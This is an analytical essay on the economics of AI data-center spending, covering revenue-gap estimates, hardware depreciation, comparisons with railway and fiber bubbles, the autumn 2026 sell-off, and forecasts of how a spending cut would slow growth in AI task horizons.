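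Bain & Company's *How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power* (2025) estimates that the industry would have to invest $500 billion a year to meet expected demand in 2030. Bain calculated that sustaining this investment would take $2 trillion in annual revenue. It based that figure on the ratio cloud companies can sustain, about $1 of capex for every $4 of revenue, rather than on a break-even point. Bain estimated that companies could supply $1.2 trillion by moving all their in-house computing budgets to the cloud and reinvesting AI savings of about 20% of their sales, marketing, customer support and research budgets. That would leave a shortfall of $800 billion.

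| Estimate | Construction covered | Test | Revenue needed per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kupperman, first version | 2025 only, $400 billion | Break even, ten-year life | $160 billion |
| Kupperman, revised | 2025 only, $400 billion | Break even, three- to five-year life | $320–480 billion |
| J.P. Morgan | Five years, over $5 trillion | 10% return | $650 billion |
| Bain | $500 billion a year by 2030 | Usual ratio of capex to cloud revenue | $2 trillion |

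The $800 billion is the new business that the industry would have to find by 2030, not a forecast of losses. David Crawford, who chairs Bain's technology practice, warned in *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (Bain & Company, 2025) that companies could build too little as well as too much. The four largest spenders will pass $500 billion in 2026, four years earlier than Bain expected. According to Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026), Alphabet's chief executive puts its annual revenue at half a trillion dollars, and its capex for the year will be about 40% of that. Bain's ratio would allow 25% of revenue.

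### What one gigawatt has to earn

The research group Epoch AI estimates that a data center typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion going to chips and other computing hardware and $14 billion to everything else. The manufacturer Foxconn estimates a similar cost of up to $47 billion per gigawatt for a site with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems, plus about $1.3 billion a year for electricity, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

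Suppose the site costs $44 billion and everything except the computing hardware lasts 14 years, which works out to $1 billion a year. Running the site costs another $2 billion a year, including Foxconn's electricity figure and an assumed $0.7 billion for staff and repairs. To keep a quarter of the rent after all these costs, a 25% operating margin, the owner must charge the total cost divided by 0.75.

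The developer that rents the site also has to pay researchers, salespeople and other staff. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic came close to breaking even with revenue 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure. The last column multiplies the rent by that ratio.

| Life of the hardware | Hardware cost per year | Total cost per year | Rent at a 25% margin | Revenue needed from customers |
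| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three years | $10 billion | $13 billion | $17.3 billion | $29.8 billion |
| Five years | $6 billion | $9 billion | $12.0 billion | $20.6 billion |
| Six years | $5 billion | $8 billion | $10.7 billion | $18.3 billion |

Shortening the hardware's life from six years to five adds an eighth to the rent, while shortening it to three adds more than 60%. The price of the site matters less. With five-year hardware, a $40 billion site needs about $11 billion in rent and a $50 billion site about $13 billion. The owner's profit in the five-year case is $3 billion before interest and tax, or 7% of the original $44 billion. That is a low return for the risk, and less than half of what CoreWeave's bonds yielded in October 2026.

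The assumed margin matters as much as the life of the chips. By Kupperman's method, the same site with five-year hardware would need $28 billion from customers instead of $20.6 billion, because he guessed that running costs would take three-quarters of revenue. He admitted he chose the resulting 25% margin because it sounded right. Anthropic's results are a better basis for estimating the margin, though they come from one company in one quarter.

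At $20.6 billion a site, the $400 billion of construction in 2025 would need about $190 billion a year from customers, close to Kupperman's first estimate. The capex planned for 2026 would need another $340 billion. The total of $530 billion is six to seven times the likely 2026 revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The true gap is smaller, since some capex pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, many of the sites have not opened, and other companies also sell AI. But even if these factors halved the required revenue, the two developers' revenue would have to more than triple to meet it.

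### The dispute over depreciation

Companies spread the price of a chip over the years they expect to use it and subtract a share, called depreciation, from each year's profits. Assuming a longer life raises reported profits in the early years without changing how much cash the company has.

In the example, an owner who expects the $30 billion of hardware to last six years records $5 billion of depreciation a year. If the hardware turns out to be useless after three years, the owner should have recorded $10 billion a year. It has therefore overstated its profits by $5 billion in each of those years and must write off the remaining $15 billion at once.

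Michael Burry, the investor who compared Nvidia to Cisco, estimated in November 2025 that the big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and that this would make Oracle's profits look 26.9% higher, according to Fortune (2025). Alphabet generally depreciates its servers and networking equipment over six years, and this equipment made up about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

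Kupperman expects a shorter life because new generations of chips arrive every year or two and make the old ones obsolete. Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs Princeton University's technology policy clinic, adds that AI work physically wears chips out, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*.

However, a chip can keep earning money long after better ones are available. The site in the example costs $2 billion a year to run. Once the owner has paid for it, renting it out for $3 billion a year is better than switching it off, even though the rent falls far short of covering the original price. A bust could therefore ruin data-center owners but leave most finished sites running, with cheaper compute for anyone who could still pay.

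Owners did not have this trouble in 2026. Anthropic said that computing bought under short-term commitments cost it significantly more than computing under its long contracts (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Sacra puts this short-term computing at $5 billion for the third quarter. A six-year life for the hardware looks reasonable when customers pay extra for whatever computing is available.

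The shortage is weaker evidence about later years. A chip installed in 2026 would still need a paying user in 2031, when it would compete with several newer generations. Prices for AI are already falling, and Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters. Meta expects to make its Muse AI more than ten times cheaper to run within a year. If cheaper AI leads people to use much more of it, old chips will stay in use. If it doesn't, Burry will have been right about the accounts. His claim is a forecast of what chips will rent for, which nobody can check yet.

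### What railways and fiber left behind

People who accept that AI is a bubble often add that it will leave something useful behind, as earlier bubbles did. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota who studies financial manias, calls the British railway mania of the 1840s the largest technology bubble in history, measured by real investment relative to the economy. In Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts*, he explains that the railway companies underestimated their costs and expected revenue much sooner than it came. Shareholders lost heavily, but nearly all the lines attracted traffic and covered their running expenses, and Britain ended up with the best railway network in the world.

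The fiber-optic boom of the late 1990s was based on an overestimate of demand. Almost everyone in the industry believed that internet traffic was growing tenfold a year, when it was only doubling. Over three years, traffic would grow a thousandfold at the first rate but only eightfold at the second. Several cable companies went bankrupt, and the survivors lost 90% or more of their peak value. But much of their money had gone into digging trenches and laying ducts, which last for decades, so later owners could cheaply pull better fiber through them.

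Shane Greenstein of Harvard Business School doubts that AI data centers will age so well. Their builders may expect them to last only three to five years, and their specialized chips are inefficient at ordinary computing. He also thinks many are too far from users to respond quickly. This last objection is the weakest. A reader of the Transformer article replied that a signal takes about 51 milliseconds to travel from San Francisco to New Orleans and back, while ChatGPT took about 530 milliseconds to begin an answer.

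Carlotta Perez, who studies technological revolutions at University College London, objects to the railway analogy for a different reason. In her account, railways, canals and the telegraph were infrastructure because they let businesses reach many more customers. AI data centers are more like expensive steel plants, because they produce something and deliver it over an internet that already exists. By this definition, even a data center that lasted a century would not be infrastructure. That weakens the analogy, but a cheap data center is still valuable to anyone who needs computing power.

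Cheap chips may not help newcomers as much as cheap fiber did. Kshirsagar argues that a startup with three-year-old chips from a fire sale could not challenge large companies that can afford the latest ones. The buildings, cooling and electrical equipment last longer than the chips, and account for $14 billion of the $44 billion in Epoch AI's estimate. Analysts at Bernstein likewise put mechanical and electrical systems at close to a third of the cost, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*.

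The electricity grid may be the better parallel to the fiber ducts. American utilities were planning to invest $1.4 trillion between 2025 and 2030, largely because of data centers. Ari Peskoe, director of the Electricity Law Initiative at Harvard Law School, told the Bulletin that long-distance transmission lines would be useful in almost any future. But local equipment built for a data center that closed would probably be mostly unnecessary, and ordinary electricity customers might have to pay for it.

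### The case that this was no bubble

The optimists' case was much stronger in late 2026 than it had been a year earlier. In 2025 sceptics could point to studies in which most companies got little or no return from their AI projects. By September 2026 more than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue over the previous twelve months. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year before, though quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from 144% to 47%.

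Cloud companies were short of capacity, unlike the fiber companies before them. Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48% in a year, and Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told analysts that demand still exceeded supply. Amazon believes its cloud business can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. These companies can see their customers' orders, so their statements are some evidence of demand, but they also have to justify their spending to shareholders.

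The optimists' third argument, that the buyers are rich enough to absorb a mistake, has weakened. Greenstein recalled that before the boom the big technology companies had piles of cash they would not spend. In mid-2025 Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle were spending 60% of their operating cash flow (the cash their businesses bring in) on capex. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the share would pass 100% in the third quarter.

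Alphabet's own share reached 121% that quarter, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes. Amazon's free cash flow over twelve months fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts, "We can fund this plan", and he is probably right, but the plan now depends partly on lenders. The older businesses are also growing more slowly. Growth in Google's search revenue fell from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third, and some investors fear that AI is drawing customers away from search.

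### How the forecasts of 2025 turned out

The pessimists of 2025 underestimated AI revenue in 2026. Kupperman wrote that there "never can be enough revenue" to cover the spending, and thought the tenfold growth needed for his first break-even figure was out of reach. By September 2026, Anthropic expected its annualized revenue to exceed $65 billion that year, and OpenAI expected to pass $40 billion. The two forecasts add up to about six times the industry revenue Kupperman had started from roughly a year earlier, but still fall well short of his revised break-even figure for the data centers of 2025 alone.

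Even optimistic forecasts for 2026 were too low. Press reports in late 2025 put Anthropic's revenue target for 2026 at $26 billion, which it passed within nine months. Another reader of the Transformer article, who thought the sceptics were too gloomy, suggested that annualized revenue from AI products might grow from $30 billion to $75 billion in the next year. OpenAI and Anthropic alone have passed that. The same reader suggested that revenue might reach $375 billion within about five years. It is too early to test that forecast, or to know whether revenue will reach the levels J.P. Morgan and Bain considered necessary.

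Forecasts of spending were too low as well. In January 2026 J.P. Morgan Asset Management expected hyperscalers to spend $533 billion on capital expenditure that year, and the four largest now plan about $200 billion more than that. If all the extra money went into sites like the one in the example, with hardware that lasts five years, customers would have to pay about $94 billion more each year to cover it.

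## From the admissions of 2025 to the market fall of autumn 2026

Between August and December 2025, the heads of several companies building AI joined the sceptics, saying in public that investors were getting carried away or that some firms would lose a great deal of money. None of them announced plans to build less. In autumn 2026, AI shares and bonds fell steeply, partly for the reasons people had given in 2025 and partly because of a scandal at Nvidia that nobody had foreseen.

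### What the industry's leaders conceded

At a private dinner in August 2025, journalists asked Sam Altman whether AI was in a bubble, and he answered "for sure", according to Transformer. He said that "investors as a whole are overexcited about AI" and that AI was also "the most important thing to happen in a very long time". Reporters were keener to ask because OpenAI had just released GPT-5 to a muted reception. Altman's example of excess was the price of startups with "three people and an idea". He did not include OpenAI, which he expected to spend trillions of dollars on data centers. He also claimed around this time that OpenAI already made a profit on answering users' questions, excluding the cost of training its models.

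Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was more willing to say that his own company could be among the losers. In September he told the podcast Access that past build-outs, such as railways and fiber, had ended in bubbles and that AI might too. He said that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be "very unfortunate", but that building too slowly and missing superintelligence would be worse. He also thought a collapse might never come if models kept improving and demand kept growing.

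Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, told a conference in Turin on October 3 that AI was in an "industrial bubble", which he distinguished from a financial one such as the banking crisis of 2008. In an industrial bubble, investors fund both good and bad ideas because they can't tell them apart, and society keeps the good ones. He cited the biotechnology boom of the 1990s, which lost investors money but produced useful drugs. He denied that high prices meant AI lacked substance, and expected its benefits to be "gigantic".

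Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and Alphabet, told the BBC in November that the boom had "elements of irrationality" and that no company would be immune if it ended, "including us". He compared AI to the internet, which had attracted too much investment and still changed the world.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the most detailed account of what could go wrong. At the New York Times's DealBook Summit on December 3, he said he was confident about the technology but worried about the economics. A data center takes a year or two to build, so a developer must commit to paying for computing before it knows what it will earn. A developer whose revenue arrives a little late can fail even if its forecasts about AI were right. Amodei said that some companies, which he declined to name, "pull the risk dial too far". He presented Anthropic as more cautious. He also saw nothing wrong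 in principle with suppliers investing in their customers.

All five men admitted that investors could lose money but denied that this would mean AI was unimportant. Zuckerberg and Pichai could say their own companies were at risk because advertising profits would cushion the loss. Altman and Amodei, who needed to keep raising money, attributed the worst excesses to others.

In *Bubble Politics*, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, suggested that Altman was protecting his credibility by distancing himself from his past enthusiasm and creating quotes he could point to once prices fell. Leicht considered this clever but obvious to policymakers, and did not think it was working. The timing only partly fits this reading. That same month, OpenAI employees reportedly planned to sell $6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion, and calling investors overexcited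 does not help such a sale. Altman may have put his long-term reputation first, as Leicht supposed, or he may have said what he thought.

Leicht also explains how a bubble could burst while AI kept improving. Investors have bet on futures that cannot all happen. If a few countries end up running AI for the whole world, the data centers that many other governments want for themselves will lack customers. If model developers keep most of the revenue, less will be left for companies that build products on their models. As it becomes clearer which future is coming, the investments that depended on the others lose their value.

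### The warnings from the Bank of England and the IMF

In October 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, said "the risk of a sharp market correction has increased". American shares were about as expensive relative to past profits as at the peak of the dot-com boom, though less extreme relative to expected profits. Five companies made up nearly 30% of the S&P 500 index, the highest share in 50 years. The committee said several developments could lower investors' expectations, including disappointing AI progress, slow adoption and electricity shortages. It also mentioned technical breakthroughs that would reduce the need for data centers, which was the fear behind the DeepSeek sell-off of January 2025.

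Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), made the same comparison with the dot-com years that week. She warned that a sharp fall would make borrowing harder around the world and hurt developing countries in particular. The IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, thought a bust would cost shareholders money but not endanger the wider financial system, because companies were not funding the build-out with debt.

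Morgan Stanley projects nearly $570 billion of AI-related debt issuance in 2026, more than double the 2025 figure, according to Minevich. By October 2026, the IMF had become more worried. In its *Global Financial Stability Report*, it counted 14 circular deals in which technology companies were using nearly $1 trillion of shares and debt to support about $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue, according to an article on the Chinese news site ifeng (2026).

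A severe fall doesn't require a bubble. *Is the AI stock boom heading for a dot-com reckoning?* (Randall, August 2026) described research which concluded that a correction could be severe whether investors were being rational or speculative. A textbook formula shows why. It divides a share's payout next year by the difference between the return investors require and the growth they expect. Suppose a share will pay $1 next year, investors require 8%, and they expect the payout to grow by 5% a year forever. The share is worth $1 divided by 3%, or about $33. If investors reasonably lower their growth forecast to 4%, which is still healthy, the share is worth $25, about a quarter less.

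Interest rates affect share prices through the same formula. If investors require a 9% return instead of 8%, the share with 5% growth again falls by a quarter, while a share with 1% growth falls by only an eighth. Rising rates would therefore lower AI companies' share prices more than most.

### From record prices to the November lows

AI shares peaked at different times. The ifeng article describes them as sliding since June, which is true of South Korean memory-chip makers but not of the American market. According to Randall, enthusiasm for AI was still driving share prices to record highs in mid-August. Nvidia and the S&P 500 both peaked on October 6.

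Lenders lost confidence in CoreWeave about a week later. They had earlier grown more confident. In November 2025 the builder Applied Digital paid 10% to borrow for a data center that CoreWeave would use, and by June 2026 it could borrow for one at 7%, according to Stan's *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (2026). CoreWeave's own bonds were riskier, and some that it sold in June yielded 9.675%. It owed $35.6 billion at the end of that month, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). In mid-October the yield on one of its bonds briefly passed 16%, and its shares lost more than 25% in the five trading days to October 16, according to Reuters figures in EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yield Briefly Tops 16% as Earnings Week Begins* (2026).

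The panic did not pass quickly. In early November, a CoreWeave bond due in 2032 again yielded over 16%, according to *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (Owen, 2026), which draws on a CNBC report. The bond pays 9.625% a year on its face value, so at a 16% yield investors would pay only about three-quarters of face value for it. CoreWeave does not owe more on bonds it has already sold, but replacing $10 billion of debt at 16% instead of June's 9.675% would cost it over $600 million more each year.

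Insurance against a CoreWeave default cost about eight times as much as insurance against an Nvidia default. Minevich cites a Reuters figure of nearly 63% for the chance that CoreWeave defaults within five years, or about 18% a year. Analysts usually derive such figures from the price of default insurance. Insurers charge extra for bearing the risk, so these figures tend to overstate the chance of default.

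Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, then resigned amid reports of alleged extramarital affairs, including one with a woman whom US officials suspected of links to Chinese intelligence (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Nvidia's regulatory filing dated his departure to November 11 and gave no reason. The shares fell 13% when the news came out on November 12, bringing Nvidia's loss of value that week to about $800 billion (AFP, 2026, *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns*). The loss later narrowed. Analysts still called Nvidia the clear leader in AI chips (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia loses its 'Godfather of AI' and now faces first big test*).

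Also in November, Anthropic held the largest initial public offering ever. Its shares rose briefly, then fell below the offer price on the fourth day of trading, according to the ifeng article. Anthropic keeps the money it raised, so the drop matters more to companies hoping to go public next. Investors who have just lost money on one new AI stock will bargain harder over the next.

Many percentages in circulation for these weeks look contradictory because they start from different days.

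| | Fall | Measured from | Measured to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S&P 500 | 11.6% | Record close, October 6 | November 20 |
| Nvidia | Over 30% | Record, October 6 | Mid-November |
| Nvidia | 48% | High for 2026 | About November 20 |
| Nvidia | Over 29% | End of October | November 20 |
| Nvidia | 12.75% | November 6 | November 13 |
| Oracle | 60% | High for 2026 | About November 20 |

Nvidia's board unanimously reinstated Huang on November 23, a day after President Trump called for his return. Trump said the attorney general had found no evidence of unlawful conduct. The company's investigation continued, as did official inquiries into how some of its most advanced chips had reached China.

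AI shares then recovered for about a week. On December 1 the Nasdaq 100 closed above its average for the previous 21 trading days for the first time in a month and a half, according to the Austrian news agency APA's *US-Börsen* (2026). Reassuring testimony by Huang in Congress and a report of ambitious revenue and investment plans at OpenAI helped lift the index.

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal fourth-quarter target, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). That implies a target of a little over $60 billion. On December 4, Nvidia fell 7.81%, the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.37%, and Oracle's shares hit their lowest price in more than three years.

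### How much of the fall was Nvidia's own trouble

Much of Nvidia's fall came before Huang's resignation became public, so the resignation can't explain all of it. If the peak price is set at 100, the 48% fall in the table puts the shares at 52 around November 20. The table also puts them 29% below their price at the end of October, so the October price was about 73. Nvidia had therefore lost roughly 27 of the 48 points before November began. The Korean newspaper Busan Ilbo (2026) reported that the shares lost 27.7% over seven trading days (November 12 to 20), which implies a price of about 72 just before the resignation became public, close to the October figure.

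The scandal explains some of the remaining 21 points. Over the five trading days to November 13, Nvidia lost 12.75% while the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq rose, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Slide 12.75% During CEO Transition as Indexes Rise* (2026). If investors had lost faith in AI as a whole that week, the Nasdaq would probably have fallen too. The next week, the selling spread to other AI companies. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026) linked the wider selling to the CEO's exit, because investors had begun to ask whether spending on AI infrastructure could continue while its main supplier had no permanent leader.

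December 4 is harder to interpret because bad news about Nvidia and OpenAI arrived together. Semafor reported that Nvidia would probably miss that day's deadline for filing its quarterly report, a day after senators had questioned Huang about chips that may have been diverted to China. An hour before the close, AMD was down 7.8% and Broadcom 8.1%, about as much as Nvidia, and CoreWeave was down 12%, according to the Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). Nvidia's troubles alone would not explain the losses at its rivals, which should have gained or at least held steady. In Tokyo, shares in SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss after the report on OpenAI's revenue.

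Interest rates cannot explain that day's fall either. Weak employment figures had lowered the yield on ten-year US government debt to 5.02%, which should have helped AI shares. More companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell, even though the index dropped 1.5%. Investors were selling AI shares in particular, and OpenAI's flat revenue is the news that best fits that pattern.

Rates probably did more damage in October. The average yield on bonds from companies with weak credit reached 8.41% in mid-October, the highest in 18 months, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). But CoreWeave was paying nearly twice that, so most of its problem was specific to the company. CNBC also linked the rising cost of AI debt in early November to new political obstacles for data centers.

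### The comparison with the dot-com bust

In *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?*, published in The Wall Street Journal on November 22, the columnist James Mackintosh (2026) compared the sell-off with the bursting of the dot-com bubble. He took technology companies that had been through both and measured how far each had fallen from its high for the year.

| | Fall from high to end of 2000 | Fall from 2026 high to about November 20 |
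| --- | --- | --- |
| Intel | 60% | 64% |
| Oracle | 37% | 60% |
| Cisco | 52% | 30% |
| Micron | 63% | 53% |
| Qualcomm | 54% | 42% |
| Seagate | 37% | 60% |
| Nvidia | 62% | 48% |

The average fall is 52% in the first column and 51% in the second, but the companies are too mixed for this close match to mean much. In 2000 Nvidia was a small maker of graphics chips, and Seagate merged with another company and later became independent again. The list also leaves out every company that the dot-com bust destroyed, so it understates investors' losses in 2000.

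The declines in the wider market were also similar. By the end of 2000 the S&P 500 had fallen almost 15% from its high, and by late November 2026 it was down 12% from its intraday high. In both years investors moved into steadier companies. Shares of utilities and makers of household staples rose more than 40% in 2000, and health-care shares had risen 24% since late April 2026.

The dot-com bust became so destructive in 2001, when a recession hurt businesses unconnected with the internet and share prices fell steeply again. Mackintosh's comparison therefore covers only the first months of a decline that lasted until late 2002. In autumn 2026 the American economy was still growing in most respects, although employers unexpectedly cut 6,000 jobs in November.

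Mackintosh was sure that what he called a "mini-bubble" in data centers and their chips had burst. Micron's shares nearly quadrupled in three months and then lost more than half their value, while chip stocks generally doubled and then fell 43%. CoreWeave's shares rose more than fourfold after its 2025 listing, then fell back to their starting price. In South Korea, ordinary investors had borrowed to buy memory-chip shares as prices climbed from a low in March to a high in June.

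Measuring losses from the peak makes some of these busts look worse than they were for people who bought early. A share that quadruples and then loses 53% is still worth nearly twice its starting price, and a group of shares that doubles and then loses 43% is still up by 14%. CoreWeave's first public shareholders had roughly broken even. People who bought near the top lost the most, especially if they used borrowed money.

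He could not tell whether a larger bubble in AI was also deflating, though he found the idea disturbingly plausible. He worried about a loop in which lower share prices lead companies to invest less, their suppliers then sell less, lenders take losses and stop lending, and demand falls further. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), summarizing the column, adds that demand could also fall because people who have lost money on shares may spend less on everything else.

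### Whether prices will recover

Some investors thought the worst was over by the start of December. "When bad headlines stop producing new lows, sellers are running out of ammunition," said the technology analyst Luke Lango, quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). AMD had just risen 8.4% in a day, and the chip company Cerebras had risen 17.29% after announcing a partnership with Nvidia. Three days later, Oracle's stock fell to a new low on bad news.

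There was better evidence for a recovery than one good week in the market. Nvidia's profits were still enormous. The credit scare of late 2025 had also faded within months, and the cost of borrowing for CoreWeave's data centers had fallen from 10% to 7%. But rallies were common during the dot-com bust. The Nasdaq rose by about a third between late May and mid-July 2000 before falling far lower. A lasting recovery would probably need better news about revenue, especially OpenAI's, because revenue was what investors doubted on December 4.

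### The stage reached by early December

Prices had certainly fallen, but the evidence for a funding squeeze was mixed and varied by company. CoreWeave could borrow only at very high rates, and Oracle's borrowing costs had risen much more than those of the richer hyperscalers. But Anthropic had just completed the largest initial share sale in history during the sell-off. Investors were therefore still willing to fund AI, even if they soon regretted the price they had paid.

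Private funding for AI companies also shrank during the year. Minevich gives totals of $239.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $153.1 billion in the second and $103.3 billion in the third, a drop of 57% over two quarters. A few giant deals can distort such totals, and OpenAI announced a very large round in February. Most of the decline came before October, while AI shares were still near their records, so the autumn panic did not cause it. The decline is weak evidence of a squeeze, but it suggests that private investors had become more selective, or had fewer very large deals to fund, before the stock market fell.

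There was no sign yet of a general spending cut. In October, the largest hyperscalers had kept their 2026 spending plans almost unchanged and said they expected to spend more in 2027. They made those statements before Huang resigned and before the press reported that OpenAI's revenue had stalled, so they don't show how the companies would respond to either. Falling share prices alone give the richest of them little reason to stop spending.

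A cut is more likely to begin with OpenAI. From 2027 it must pay Oracle an average of $60 billion a year, more than its annualized revenue at the end of November. OpenAI can cover the difference by growing or raising more money. If it does neither, it will have made the timing error Amodei described, and Oracle will have borrowed to build data centers for a customer that cannot pay for all of them.

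## The claim that a bust would slow dangerous progress

Some people who fear advanced AI would welcome a spending cut because it would give researchers and governments more time to prepare for dangerous systems. Researchers do not yet know how to keep control of AI systems more capable than people, and governments are still working out what to require of the companies that build them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in September 2026 even Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down, because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. A developer that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, but a bust could slow many developers at once without requiring them to agree.

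The argument is that better models require more compute, and therefore more investment, so less investment would mean slower progress. A reader made this case to Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, in response to a post about a possible crash in AI shares. The reader thought a bust would affect AI far more than most technologies. Apple had over $250 billion in cash in 2017 and no good way to invest it, so a shortage of investors would hardly have held back the iPhone. AI progress, by contrast, has depended on exponentially growing investment. Todd agreed that AI would slow down a lot if investment in compute fell sharply and stayed low, but doubted that a crash in share prices would necessarily cause this.

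### From compute growth to capability growth

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) calculates how much AI progress would slow if compute grew less quickly. It measures progress by the time horizon, which is how long a task can take a skilled person and still be completed by an AI agent at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues), after timing human experts on the tasks. An agent with a two-hour horizon at 50% reliability is predicted to succeed half the time on tasks that take those experts two hours, though the agent usually finishes much faster. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

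The calculation starts with effective compute, which is the compute used for training (C) multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods (A). If a new method produces an equally good model with half the computing, A doubles. The time horizon, Y, depends only on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Methods improve because researchers run experiments, which also use compute. If E is experimental compute, the speed of improvement is

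dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth of efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That percentage holds steady only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so in the long run efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. If experimental compute stopped growing, efficiency would still rise, but by a smaller percentage each year.

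The horizon's growth rate is then k × (growth of C + growth of A), where k is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. If training and experiments keep their shares of a developer's total research compute, both grow at the same rate, and the result is

growth of Y = k × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

The horizon and research compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so k must have been constant over that period. If k stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon. The rate being halved is exponential, so compute that had been growing fivefold a year would then grow about 2.2-fold.

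Whitfill and colleagues estimate k at about 0.454 and cite an estimate for OpenAI that puts λ/β at about 0.95. With these numbers, a training run ten times larger multiplies the horizon by 2.8 if the methods stay the same. Ten times more experimental compute eventually multiplies it by another 2.7 through better methods, which makes the horizon nearly eight times as long in total.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

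To check whether k is constant, Whitfill and colleagues needed models that used the same methods but differed in training compute. They chose two families of open models that each come in several sizes, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They measured Llama's horizons directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred Qwen's from other benchmarks.

If k is constant, plotting horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line with the same slope for both model families. With a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, a single slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation across 30 data points (an R² of 0.906). The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, so some sizes used their compute less efficiently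 than others. Correcting for this raised the R² to 0.949.

This is decent evidence for the first equation and none for the second. Llama and Qwen show what happens when compute changes and methods stay the same, but a bust would also affect how fast methods improve, and nobody tested that. The historical trends don't settle the question, because staff also grew steadily during those years and could have produced some of the progress that the formula attributes to compute. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive.

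### The projected delays

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025, and assumed that growth would then continue at the 2029–2030 rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at about the historical pace until roughly 2028 and more slowly afterward. An AI that can do month-long tasks at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one that can do them at 80% reliability arrives seven years later than the trend suggests.

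The slowdown delays the higher standard more because AI would reach it later anyway, so more of the remaining progress falls in the slow years. If k also falls as training runs grow, as the flattening line may indicate, the delays lengthen, and a one-week horizon at 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead of two.

OpenAI projected rapid growth followed by slower growth, with no bust. If slower growth alone causes a four-year delay, a cut in spending should cause a longer one. But some of that delay would have happened anyway, so only the additional delay should be attributed to the bust.

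### From one week to one month

METR's latest measurements allow a simpler calculation. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the time-horizon results. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks that models can finish has been doubling every 3.6 months.

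If a working month has four weeks, going from one week to one month takes two doublings. If a spending cut halves the growth of compute immediately, each doubling takes twice as long.

| Doubling time before the cut | Doubling time after the cut | One-month horizon without the cut | One-month horizon with the cut | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 months (2019–2025 trend) | 14 months | after 14 months | after 28 months | 14 months |
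| 3.6 months (recent trend) | 7.2 months | after 7.2 months | after 14.4 months | 7.2 months |

The same cut in compute growth would therefore cause only half as much delay on the recent trend as on the old one. Later milestones would be delayed longer. A horizon of 64 weeks, somewhat more than a working year, is six doublings away, so halving compute growth would delay it by 42 months on the old trend and 22 months on the recent one.

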